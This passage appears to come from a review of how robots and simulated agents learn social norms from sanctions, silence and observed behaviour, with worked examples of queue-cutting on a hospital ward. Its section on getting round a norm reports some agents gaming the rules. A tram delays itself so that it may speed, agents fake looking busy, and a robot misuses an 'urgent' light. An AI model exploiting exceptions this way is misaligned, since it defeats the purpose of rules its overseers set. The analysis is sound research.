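after an incorrect act: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The next table applies these formulas to three kinds of trainer, with ε = 0.2. The last column assumes the learner initially thought the act equally likely to be correct or incorrect.

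| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a correct act | Silence after an incorrect act | Chance that an act met with silence was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26% | 74% | 26% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 74% | 26% | 74% |

People differ in how they use praise and punishment when training. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) classified 227 online training sessions. The trainer mostly praised in 125 of them, both praised and punished in 93, mostly punished in 6 and rarely did either in 3. Thomaz likewise found that people gave a robot more positive than negative feedback.

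A learner that doesn't know its trainer's habits can work them out from the acts it is already sure about. If the trainer said nothing after several obvious mistakes, her silence probably means disapproval. One of the algorithms that Loftin and colleagues tested estimates these habits and, for each situation, chooses the action with the highest score:

score = α × (times praised − times punished) + β × (times met with silence)

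Here α is positive, while β is positive if this trainer's silences tend to follow correct acts and negative if they tend to follow incorrect ones. In one study, participants taught an animated dog to run towards rats approaching a cornfield from twelve points. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with this algorithm, compared with 23% for a version that learned nothing from silence because it assumed the trainer both praised and punished. Only 26 people completed a session, and many had experience training dogs, which may have made their silences unusually consistent.

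People in a queue almost never praise anyone for waiting, so μ₊ is close to 1. The 73% rate of inaction that Désilets and colleagues found suggests a μ₋ of about 0.73. If nobody misjudges the act, silence is then 1 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.4, times as likely after an acceptable act as after a violation. A robot that was 50% sure that cutting through was acceptable should become about 58% sure after one silence. This increase is probably still too large, since people in the queue may not have noticed the robot cutting through.

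Savarimuthu and colleagues' agents give much more weight to the absence of sanctions. In one experiment, the waiters stopped punishing non-tippers partway through and later started again. The agents regularly checked whether they could still find the norm, and all of them had dropped it within 200 rounds of the last punishments, although the tipping customers presumably kept tipping. These agents can't tell whether a norm has ended or has only temporarily stopped being enforced.

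Some signals also have several uses. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a sanction is difficult, and they assume their agents can recognise a yell as one. A car horn is harder to interpret, because drivers use it to complain, warn and greet friends. Suppose a cyclist new to a city hears a horn as she moves into a bus lane. If drivers complained about 30% of such moves where there was a norm against them and 5% where there wasn't, a complaint would multiply the odds of a norm by six and raise her confidence from 50% to 86%. But suppose a horn also sounds on another 20% of these occasions for unrelated reasons. The chance of hearing one is then 50% with the norm and 25% without it, so the odds only double and her confidence should rise to 67%. She can better judge what the horn meant by checking whether the driver is looking at her and whether a pedestrian has just stepped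 into the road.

### Intentions and outcomes

The restaurant records list only completed acts. If a customer tries to tip but finds his wallet empty, the record shows only that he didn't tip. A waiter who saw him searching his pockets might well react differently than to a customer who never tried. To trace a sanction to its cause, a learner has to consider what the person was trying to do as well as what happened.

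*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) tested how much people's moral judgments depend on what a person believed would happen, what they wanted to happen and what did happen. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether she believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, whether it was permissible, how much blame the person deserved and how much punishment. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

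| Judgement | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether harm occurred hardly affected judgements of wrongness, but it clearly affected blame and punishment. If Jenny means to burn her partner and fails, people will think her behaviour almost as wrong as if she had succeeded, but they will want to punish her less. A learner that observes only sanctions and judges wrongness by their severity would therefore underestimate the wrongness of failed attempts and overestimate that of accidents.

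Belief also mattered more than desire for all four judgements. Cushman gives the example of serving cake to a guest. Someone who believes the cake is poisonous does wrong by serving it, even without wishing the guest harm, but someone who only hopes it is poisonous, without believing it is, seems to do nothing wrong.

The exact balance may depend on the method. A later experiment, *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, also found that intent had a much larger effect than outcome, with standardised effects of 1.68 and 0.53. But it didn't find the expected difference in how much wrongness and blame depended on intent. In the part of the experiment that tested this, intent shifted wrongness ratings by 2.98 points and blame ratings by 2.91.

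Outcomes can matter more when people's own money is involved. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player divide $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. One die usually kept all the money for the roller, one split it equally and one gave it all away, but any die could produce any of these results. The other player knew what each die usually did and could add up to $9 to the roller's money or take up to $9 away, at no cost. Of the 30 people in this role, 11 responded only to the outcome, 14 responded to both the outcome and the choice of die, and none responded only to the choice. The other five did the same thing whatever the die or outcome.

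On average, rollers were treated $4.29 worse after a selfish outcome than after an equal split, and $1.47 worse when they had chosen the selfish die. About half of the outcome effect also appeared in a version where the roller had no choice of die, so that half probably reflected a wish to even out the money. The rest suggests that people hold someone responsible for a bad result that person had some control over, even if the person was trying to be fair.

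The kind of sanction also matters. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, used a similar game with $4 and two dice. One group could add to or subtract from the roller's money, and another could keep their partner for the next round or switch to a new one.

| Response available | Sensitive to the choice of die | Sensitive to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract money | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
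| Stay or switch partner | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

Avoiding someone is therefore better evidence than fining them of what people think they were trying to do. Martin and Cushman suggest that people evolved to punish accidents because punishment teaches others to take more care, while intentions better predict whether someone will make a good partner. They admit that the teaching explanation doesn't fit the game itself, because someone who rolled the fair die had already made the fairest choice available. They think the players were following an impulse that is useful in other situations.

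A sanction that follows a bad outcome may still be aimed at an intention. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a "backwards inference" in which people use the outcome to judge what someone had in mind. A man who knocks over a drink while passing through a queue may look careless or hostile, though the same movement would have seemed harmless if the glass had stayed upright. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* notes that people may rely more on outcomes when they are under mental strain, so a busy nurse's reaction to an honest mistake may not reliably show how the ward judges it.

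### Learning from attempts

These findings mean that a learner should record the attempt, its apparent purpose and its result separately. A single reward value can't do this. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) note in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that an ordinary reward function doesn't distinguish reward for intentions from reward for outcomes.

Suppose a visitor heads for a gap in the queue, a trolley blocks his way and someone says, "Excuse me, we're waiting." He hasn't gained anything and nobody has lost their place, so the reproach can't be for the result. The robot should conclude that people object to trying to cut through, and become more confident that they object to cutting through as well, since people would rarely mind the attempt but not the act. In one respect this is better evidence than a reproach after a successful attempt, which might have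 been for treading on someone's foot. But the speaker may have misread the visitor. If he was walking over to look at a notice, the reproach is still evidence of the norm, but not that he broke it. The reproach also doesn't settle how the robot should mark its own attempt at 08:50, which also depends on whether the norm was in force by then.

If nobody comments on a failed attempt, the robot should learn less than it does from silence after a completed act. People may not have realised that it was an attempt, or they may have thought it wrong but not worth mentioning once it had failed, as Cushman's results on wrongness and blame suggest. If people stayed silent after 90% of failed attempts and 73% of completed violations, silence after a failed attempt would multiply the odds that cutting through was acceptable by only 1.1, compared with 1.4 after a completed act.

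People can also overlook an attempt when something else goes wrong at the same time. In another of Cushman's experiments, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad in the false belief that they will kill him. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies from an allergy to hazelnuts already in the salad. When the rival died, 34.5% of participants gave the runner no prison time, compared with 19.5% when the rival was unharmed. In a repeat with new participants, the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman thinks a death makes people look for its cause, and some who find it elsewhere stop considering what the runner meant to do. The result comes from a single pair of stories, but it is a reason not to infer much from people's silence about an attempt when they had something more serious to deal with.

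The norm is harder to infer when people punish only the harmful outcome. Suppose several visitors cut through the queue without trouble, and then one knocks a cup of tea out of someone's hand while cutting through and gets told off. People may not mind cutting through but expect others to look where they are going. They may dislike it but object only when it causes damage. Or the person whose tea was spilled may just be angry, whatever the norm is. Seeing more spills wouldn't help the robot choose between these explanations if every spill involved someone cutting through.

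The robot needs to see cutting through the queue and spilling a drink happen separately. If people are just as annoyed with someone who goes round the queue and spills a drink, they probably told the visitor off for the spill. If they are noticeably harsher with the visitor who cut through, they probably object to that too. They may also show this silently, for example by closing the gap when they see the visitor coming back. In the meantime, the robot can learn to keep clear of people's cups without deciding whether it is allowed to use the gap.

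## Can agents learn norms by treating sanctions as rewards or labels?

A robot can respond to a reprimand without working out what it was for or stating a rule. If every reprimand lowers its reward, reinforcement learning will steer it away from whatever usually precedes one. Alternatively, it can store each reaction as a label on the behaviour that preceded it, and learn to predict which behaviour will meet with disapproval.

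### Sanctions as negative rewards

The simplest way to treat sanctions as rewards is to subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward for each sanction, as Li and colleagues do. The agent then needs no concept of a norm, only an estimate of how much reward each action earns. Suppose cutting through the queue saves the delivery robot time worth 1 point, a telling-off takes away 3 points, and people object 27% of the time, which is how often participants in Désilets and colleagues' study chose to react at all. Cutting through then earns 1 − 0.27 × 3 = 0.19 points on average, so the robot will keep doing it. If a telling-off takes away 4 points, the average falls to −0.08 and the robot will go round. But if people object only 10% of the time at night, cutting through earns 0.6 points then, even with the 4-point penalty. A robot with a clock will therefore learn to go round by day and cut through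 at night, because it has learned how reliably people enforce the norm rather than the norm itself.

In their research roadmap *From social interaction to ethical AI*, Rolf, Crook and Steil (2019) proposed using the loss of social contact as the signal. A robot that valued company would be punished whenever people turned away from it, so nobody would need to press a button. One advantage is that people already respond this way. In Martin and Cushman's experiment, the choice to leave a partner also depended more on the partner's intentions than fines did. But people also leave robots for reasons other than disapproval, such as the end of visiting hours, and a robot would need some way to tell the difference.

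Rolf and colleagues also doubt that plain reinforcement learning is enough, whatever signal it learns from. It adds up all rewards and penalties, so good conduct can offset a serious wrong. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per delivery and loses 50 for knocking a patient over. If charging down the corridor lets it make 60 extra deliveries for every patient it knocks over, charging is the better policy. With a penalty of 500, charging would still be better if it allowed more than 500 extra deliveries per patient. People would not accept 500 punctual deliveries as permission for a human porter to knock a patient over.

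They also object that a robot learning by trial and error has to try an act to learn about it, and some acts are too serious to try even once. If a robot picks at random among ten actions 1% of the time, and one of those actions is pushing someone, it will push about ten people in its first 10,000 decisions. Training in simulation avoids the injuries, but then the programmer has to know in advance how people would react. Seeing others punished wouldn't help a basic reward learner, because their punishments don't change its own reward.

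One way around this is to give the agent a second motive. To explain their laboratory results, Andrighetto and colleagues simulated players whose willingness to contribute depended on both their own payoff and how salient the norm was to them. Players could follow the norm more or less strongly depending on what they observed during the game. But the researchers had to build the norm into the players, so the simulation doesn't explain how a newcomer would learn the norm.

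### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky and colleagues designed the Classifier Norm Model to learn from every sanction in a group. They had in mind situations such as a road that human drivers share with self-driving cars from competing companies. The companies won't reveal what their cars are rewarded for, but everyone can hear sanctions such as honking.

In the model, a sanctioning opportunity arises when one agent can sanction another. It counts as a disapproval event if the agent does so with its next action, and as an approval event if it doesn't. A public record stores who had the opportunity, whom they could have sanctioned, the context and the result. The context is what the potential sanctioner had seen. It could include that agent's whole history, but the experiments used a single image from just before the decision. One image is enough when offenders carry visible traces of what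 they did, like a child with chocolate round its mouth after stealing a biscuit.

Suppose that four people were standing in the queue on the ward, all of them able to object. The record for cutting through would be:

| Time | Who cut through | Disapproval events | Approval events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A visitor | 0 | 4 |
| 09:10 | The robot | 0 | 4 |
| 09:20 | Another visitor | 1 | 3 |

Each agent uses the public record to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes in a context and produces a probability p of disapproval. Training reduces the average of the following error:

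after a disapproval event: −log p

after an approval event: −log(1 − p)

If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of disapproval, its error is 0.11 when disapproval follows and 2.30 when it doesn't. On the ward's record, the error is smallest when the predicted chance is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

The agent then uses the classifier to decide whom to punish. When it punishes someone, it receives a bonus, α, if the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more, and a penalty, β, if the chance is lower. It receives neither if it doesn't punish. In the main experiments, β was twice α.

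No norm exists at the start, because the agents act at random. By chance, they punish some behaviour slightly more than the rest, their classifiers learn this, and they start punishing that behaviour more. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Désilets and colleagues' participants also copied how others punished, but they didn't change their minds about how inappropriate the behaviour was. An agent with this classifier can't distinguish between what is inappropriate and what gets punished, because it judges whether behaviour is acceptable only by predicting whether someone will punish it.

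The classifier also affects only how the agent treats others. The agent learns whom to punish from sanctions it observes, but how to behave only from sanctions it receives. This works in a group where every member uses the model, because shared observations make everyone's punishments more consistent and easier to learn from. A single robot with this design might learn from watching visitors to tell people off for cutting through the queue, but keep doing so itself until someone told it off. To apply the classifier to its own conduct, it would have to work out what it looks like to the people in the queue.

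### Berries and pollution

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two simulated games. In the first, 16 agents share 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. The more sites a colour occupies, the faster it grows, so the group does best if it plants only one colour. But half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half have the same preference for green. All of them would also rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see which agents haven't been planting. Agents punish each other with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

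In the second game, agents eat apples, which grow better if the group concentrates on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. Cleaning both equally achieves nothing. Here too, agents have to agree on a goal and then resist leaving the work to others.

The comparison groups used the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the bonus and penalty for punishing. Groups with the full model had higher average returns in both games, across 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game. These returns included the losses from punishment but not the artificial bonuses. In the berry game, the most common colour came to occupy more than half the sites on average. Agents with the full model fired about as many beams as the comparison groups in the berry game and more in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from how they used the beams, not from punishing less. Individual runs varied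 widely, so some groups may not have benefited.

The researchers then changed parts of the model in the pollution game, with ten runs of each version.

| Change to the model | Effect on the group's return |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises early, then falls quickly |
| Agents learn only from sanctions they witness | Better than the comparison groups, worse than the full model |
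| Bonus and penalty both set at 0.9, just below the value of an apple | Slightly worse than the full model, still better than the comparison groups |

The second result is encouraging for robots, because places such as hospitals don't keep a public record of every sign of disapproval. The first is more troubling. In the full model, the classifier stops learning after 50 or 100 million steps. Without this cut-off, it may forget the norm once punishment has stopped the offence, because it gets no new examples. Another possibility is that agents keep hitting hard-working neighbours by accident, and the classifier learns to recommend punishing them. Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't establish which explanation was right. Either way, a classifier that has stopped learning can't adapt when the group's norms change. Savarimuthu and colleagues' restaurant agents had the opposite weakness, dropping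 the tipping norm soon after the waiters stopped enforcing it.

### Counting silence as approval

Treating every unpunished moment as approval is a strong assumption. In the driving example that Vinitsky and colleagues give, every time step in which a driver could honk and doesn't counts as approval. If a driver follows a swerving car for a minute and honks once, one-second time steps would produce 59 approvals and one disapproval, while half-second steps would produce 119 approvals and one disapproval for the same behavior. Even in the simulation, an agent that doesn't punish may not be approving. It may be on its way to a berry, since agents can't fire and move in the same step. Agents also sometimes fire at a rival to get to a berry first, which is wrongly recorded as disapproval.

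The training procedure makes the assumption less damaging than it looks. Each training update samples 32 disapproval events and 1,024 approval events and averages the error separately for each kind, so both kinds count equally. The classifier therefore learns whether a context is more common before punishment than before silence, which is equivalent to learning whether that context draws punishment more often than average.

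Suppose the robot records 1,000 acts on the ward. People cut through the queue 100 times and draw 27 rebukes, while the other 900 acts draw 9. A classifier that learned the rate of rebukes would give cutting through a score of 27%, and with a threshold of 50% the robot would count it as acceptable. If rebukes and silences get equal total weight, the classifier compares the share of rebukes that followed cutting through (27 of 36, or 75%) with the share of silences that did (73 of 964, or about 8%). Its score for cutting through is then 75 ÷ (75 + 8), or about 90%.

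A drawback of this solution is that some behaviour will always draw more punishment than average. On a ward where nobody minded anything and people occasionally rebuked others because they were in a bad mood, the robot would still mark some acts as disapproved. It would also miss offences that people rarely notice, such as reading a patient's notes over someone's shoulder. A learner that estimated what each person's silence meant, as Loftin and colleagues' dog-training algorithm did, would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would need to know more about the people it was watching than a public record of sanctions contains.

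### A pointless rule that helped

In the Classifier Norm Model, agents learn to comply only if others punish them consistently, and punishing well takes practice. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied whether an arbitrary rule could provide that practice.

Their agents collected berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps and then reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one was to blame. Some groups had no rules. Others had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a third set had an additional taboo on a harmless berry. An agent that broke a taboo changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it couldn't see this itself. Any agent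 could punish any other, with the following results in points:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Has not broken a taboo | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Groups without rules never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, but groups with a taboo did, because punishment came much sooner after eating a berry than the poison's effects did. In both kinds of group with rules, the agents first stopped punishing innocent neighbours, then got better at punishing offenders, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries.

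The groups with the extra, pointless taboo learned to avoid the poison faster. They had more offences to punish early on, so they became better at punishing. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the groups with one taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that the groups with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

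Differences between groups under the same rules also fit this explanation, though less firmly. Among the 15 groups with one taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39 and not statistically significant. To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers put each one in an empty room with a single berry or offender. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish the offender and more reluctant to eat the poison, so their better behaviour didn't depend on the rest of the group being present.

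The experiment supports only a limited conclusion about norm learning. The researchers chose the taboos, made offenders visible and rewarded agents for punishing them, so no agent had to discover what the norm was. An earlier version, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), acknowledges this and warns that the group's total earnings benefited only in the middle of training. After that, losses from enforcing a useless rule may have offset the benefit.

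### Useless and harmful norms

Köster and colleagues' agents could not tell the useful taboo from the useless one by the punishment, since an offender lost 35 points for breaking either. This suggests a general objection to learning from sanctions. The learner will adopt any norm the group enforces, even a pointless or cruel one. In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, for example, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because they had happened to plant and protect them early on. The researchers accept that in some games their model might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

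Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) put the point more generally in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*. In their model, every member of a group applies the same table of rewards and punishments, which depend on each person's role. They note that the right table could steer learners towards any behaviour. Suppose farming earns 5 points and guarding the village earns 2, so nobody stands guard. If four farmers each give the guard 1 point, guarding earns 6 and farming 4, and someone will take the job. The same transfers would produce a guard even if the village had no enemies.

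One reply is that a robot has to learn pointless norms to get along with people, who have plenty of them. Köster and colleagues mention societies that expect men to wear trousers rather than skirts. An outsider may also be wrong about which norms are pointless. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution before eating it, which prevents long-term health problems, but people often don't know the reason. A newcomer who skipped the soaking because it seemed like a superstition could become ill. These are good reasons to learn norms that look arbitrary, but they don't justify learning norms that do obvious harm.

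Another reply is to select norms by their results. Yaman and colleagues started with a random table of rules, repeatedly made small changes to it, and kept each change that raised the group's average payoff minus a penalty for each rule. The groups ended up compensating members who took necessary but badly paid jobs, and they earned more than groups of purely selfish or purely altruistic agents. But this method requires measuring everybody's payoff and trying out alternative norms, which a delivery robot can't do. The average can also rise while a few people become much worse off.

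Explanations may also help. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), simulated agents gave reasons for their violations, and others considered these reasons when deciding whether to sanction the violators and when looking for alternative norms. The resulting norms improved cohesion and helped the agents meet their goals. On the ward, a visitor who cuts through the queue might explain that her father has just collapsed. If everyone then lets her pass, an observer has evidence of an exception, and the group has a reason to add it to the norm. This depends on people giving honest reasons.

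Reasonable norms can also become outdated. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem for agents that learn norms from children's stories, since stories from even ten years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion. A classifier that stops learning has the same problem. It might help to keep training it on a mixture of old and new sanctions, gradually giving the old ones less weight, but Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test this.

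The objection is stronger against robots that punish than against robots that only comply. A robot that takes the long way round for no good reason wastes a few seconds, but if it also tells visitors off for taking the short way, it makes the norm harder for everyone else to abandon, and other robots may learn from its example.

### Getting round a norm

An agent may learn to escape even a good norm. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), describes norm avoidance, in which an agent takes advantage of an exception instead of doing what the norm is meant to achieve. For example, a driverless tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is running late. Because it is rewarded for carrying more passengers, it learns to wait at a stop until it is late and then speed, without ever breaking the rule as written.

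Alcaraz defines using an exception to a norm as avoidance if the agent could have reached its goal while complying with the norm, or if it brought about the exception without needing to do so for another legitimate goal. For example, driving on the pavement to get around an obstacle is avoidance if the car could have taken a detour, but not if the obstacle blocks the only road.

Alcaraz compared four methods on six small test cases. One method maximised only the task reward. The other three ranked their aims in strict order, so a lower aim affected the choice only between options that were equally good on every higher aim.

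| Method | Order of aims | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Fewest violations, no use of exceptions the agent caused, reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As above, but with reaching goals and general compliance before reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but the agent may use an exception it caused while pursuing another legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

The reward-only agent scored low, but only two of its five failures exploited an exception. In the other three, it simply violated the norm. It received no penalty for either, so it had not learned from sanctions. Alcaraz supplied the norms and their exceptions and designed the cases to cover different forms of the problem. The results therefore show that norm avoidance can increase an agent's reward, but not how often an agent trained on sanctions would discover it.

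The strict order of aims answers one of Rolf and colleagues' objections, because no number of deliveries can make up for a violation that the robot could have avoided. But these agents still have to try harmful acts, since they learn by trial and error which paths lead to violations.

In an early version of the berry game, agents that learn from sanctions found a related trick. Once almost every site had the same colour, there was little left to plant. Agents that had done their share turned grey when they ate, and others mistook them for free riders. These agents learned to keep recolouring berries to look busy. Vinitsky and colleagues had to change the game to let agents keep their colour for longer.

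A robot on the ward could similarly learn to misuse an exception. Suppose people let it cut through the queue whenever its "urgent" light is on. Because nobody objects, the robot receives no penalty, and its classifier learns that cutting through with the light on is acceptable. If the robot can control the light, it will soon learn to switch it on for every delivery, even for newspapers. To recognise this as a violation, it would need an explicit rule that the exception depends on what it is carrying.

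## Can agents infer an explicit rule from sanctions?

People can read an explicit rule and correct it, and a robot can use it to check anyone's behaviour, including its own past actions. But the robot first has to work out which rule people are enforcing, often from only a few sanctions.

Savarimuthu and colleagues' restaurant agents inferred explicit rules by searching the events before each sanction for patterns. Another approach is to start with a list of possible rules and use Bayesian updating to estimate the probability of each.

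### Norms as functions

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a framework they call norm-augmented Markov games. A Markov game models several agents in a shared world. At each step, every agent chooses an action, the world changes as a result, and each agent receives its own reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add a set of norms that the agents believe in to varying degrees.

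Each norm is a function that takes the history of an agent's behaviour and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it didn't. For example, the function for "don't cut through the queue" returns 1 for the crossings at 09:00, 09:10 and 09:20 in the ward's log. It returns 0 for 08:50, when the trolley blocked the robot from getting through. A norm against trying to cut through would need a separate function.

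The norms come in two forms. A prohibition consists of an action and an effect, and an agent violates it when the action produces the effect. In the simulated world, for instance, an agent must not move onto a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. A cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty, for example, has to clean it within 20 steps. On the ward, a robot might have to fetch a cleaner within five minutes of spilling something.

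The learner updates its belief in each rule after watching what the others do:

Pₜ₊₁(ν) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) × Pₜ(ν)

Here ν is the rule, Pₜ(ν) is the learner's current belief in it, and π is the probability that the others would take the actions a in situation s, after history h, if the rule held. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner repeats the calculation assuming the rule doesn't hold, then scales the two results to add up to 1.

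To calculate π, the learner assumes that the others know the norms and take them into account when planning. The probability of each action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's long-term value minus the penalty for any violation. Suppose cutting through the queue is worth 1 point more than going round, and the penalty for violating a norm is 1 point. With a norm against cutting through, the two routes are equally attractive and people cut through 50% of the time. Without one, they cut through 73% of the time. Seeing a visitor go round therefore multiplies the learner's odds that the norm exists by about 1.9, and seeing one cut through multiplies them by about 0.7.

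These beliefs then affect the learner's own reward:

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − sum over violated norms of (belief in the norm × cost of violating it)

If a robot gains 1 point by cutting through and loses 3 for a violation, it will start going around once it is more than a third sure that the norm exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used simpler methods in their experiments. Some agents complied with every rule they were at least 95% sure of, while others regularly drew a new set of rules to follow at random, choosing likelier rules more often.

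### Learning from compliance and violation

The simulated world has apples, a river and patches of territory. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. The agents have different roles, such as cleaner and farmer. In the first experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms while a newcomer watched and acted alongside them for 300 steps. The newcomer had a list of 68 possible rules and gave each one a 5% chance of being in force.

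The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that reinforcement learners have needed, but their newcomer had a large head start because it already had a list of rules and a reasonably accurate model of its world. The exception was a norm that farmers must pay cleaners, of which the newcomer was on average only 40% sure at the end. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that there was no such norm.

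The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody was following. The table shows its final results, counting a rule as learned if the newcomer was at least 95% sure of it.

| Norms the group followed | Share of these norms that the newcomer learned | Share of the rules it learned that were real norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

Some of the false rules prohibited things that never happened. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that it rarely got very dirty. The newcomer never saw anyone walking about when it was more than 55% dirty, and concluded that this was forbidden. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The newcomer calculated each rule's probability as if no other rule existed, so seeing a cleaner work on a very dirty river made the newcomer more confident in separate rules to clean at 30%, 35% and 40%.

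In another experiment, agents had limited lifespans, and newcomers replaced those that died. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations could disappear even when they lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a newcomer had few agents to learn it from. Agents also resampled which rules to follow every ten steps, so they could abandon an obligation halfway through.

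Groups that started without norms also came to agree on some. An agent would try out a rule, others would take its behaviour as evidence, and the rule spread. Many of these rules were pointless, such as one against moving while facing east.

These experiments included no sanctions, so the agents learned entirely from seeing others comply with norms or violate them. Such evidence can be hard to use. Li and colleagues found that language models' beliefs about norms hardly improved after the models watched others comply. On the ward, a robot that learned this way would also ignore the most informative event, the telling-off at 09:20. If it started out 20% sure of a norm against cutting through and used the figures above, seeing two visitors cut through would lower its confidence to about 10%, and the telling-off would not change that.

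### Adding sanctions to the calculation

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that their framework has room for sanctions. To use them as evidence, the learner needs one more likelihood term:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the behaviour with the norm ÷ chance without it) × (chance of the reaction with the norm ÷ chance without it)

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, had already used a term like this. Their observer assumes that people notice a violation with probability p_obs, sanction a violation they have noticed with probability p_sanc, and punish someone for reasons unrelated to any norm with probability p_pun. The chances of a sanction are then:

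after a violation: p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc

after an acceptable act: p_pun

Suppose people on the ward notice 60% of crossings, object to half of the ones they notice if a norm forbids them, and reproach 1% of acceptable acts because they are in a bad mood. A violation then has about a 31% chance of drawing a reproach, close to the 27% of cases in which participants in the study by Désilets and colleagues chose to react.

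For the ward's log, the robot can round this to 30% and start by assuming a 20% chance that a norm forbids cutting through. If it considers only the reactions, its belief changes as follows.

| Time | What the robot observes | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | A trolley blocks its way | 1 | 20% |
| 09:00 | A visitor cuts through and nobody reacts | 0.70 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.71 | 15% |
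| 09:10 | The robot cuts through and nobody reacts | 0.70 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.71 | 11% |
| 09:20 | A visitor cuts through and someone tells him off | 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30 | 79% |

The two silences nearly halve the robot's confidence, but a single reproach then raises it above its starting level. A second, independent reproach would raise it to 99%. The calculation assumes that the norm didn't change during the morning. If it might have changed after 09:10, the 79% is not the probability that a norm was already in force at that time.

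The answer also depends on the robot's estimates of how people react, as the next table shows.

| Chance that people reproach a violation | Chance that they reproach an acceptable act | Chance of a norm at 09:10 | Chance of a norm at 09:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 11% | 79% |
| 30% | 5% | 12% | 45% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.3% | 19% |

On a ward with more bad-tempered people, one reproach would leave the robot unsure. If people there also almost always spoke up about violations, the two silences would be such strong evidence against a norm that the robot should attribute the reproach to bad temper. The robot therefore needs to learn how often people on this ward object, which it could do by watching what happens when someone breaks a norm it already knows.

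The robot can also treat the visitors' choices as evidence. The two visitors who cut through are some evidence against a norm, and including them lowers the final figure from 79% to about 64%. If three more visitors then went round the queue, the figure would rise to about 92%, even if nobody said anything more.

People seem to combine evidence in much the same way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. The other is about litter. In both, participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after the violation, but their estimate rose if the onlooker objected.

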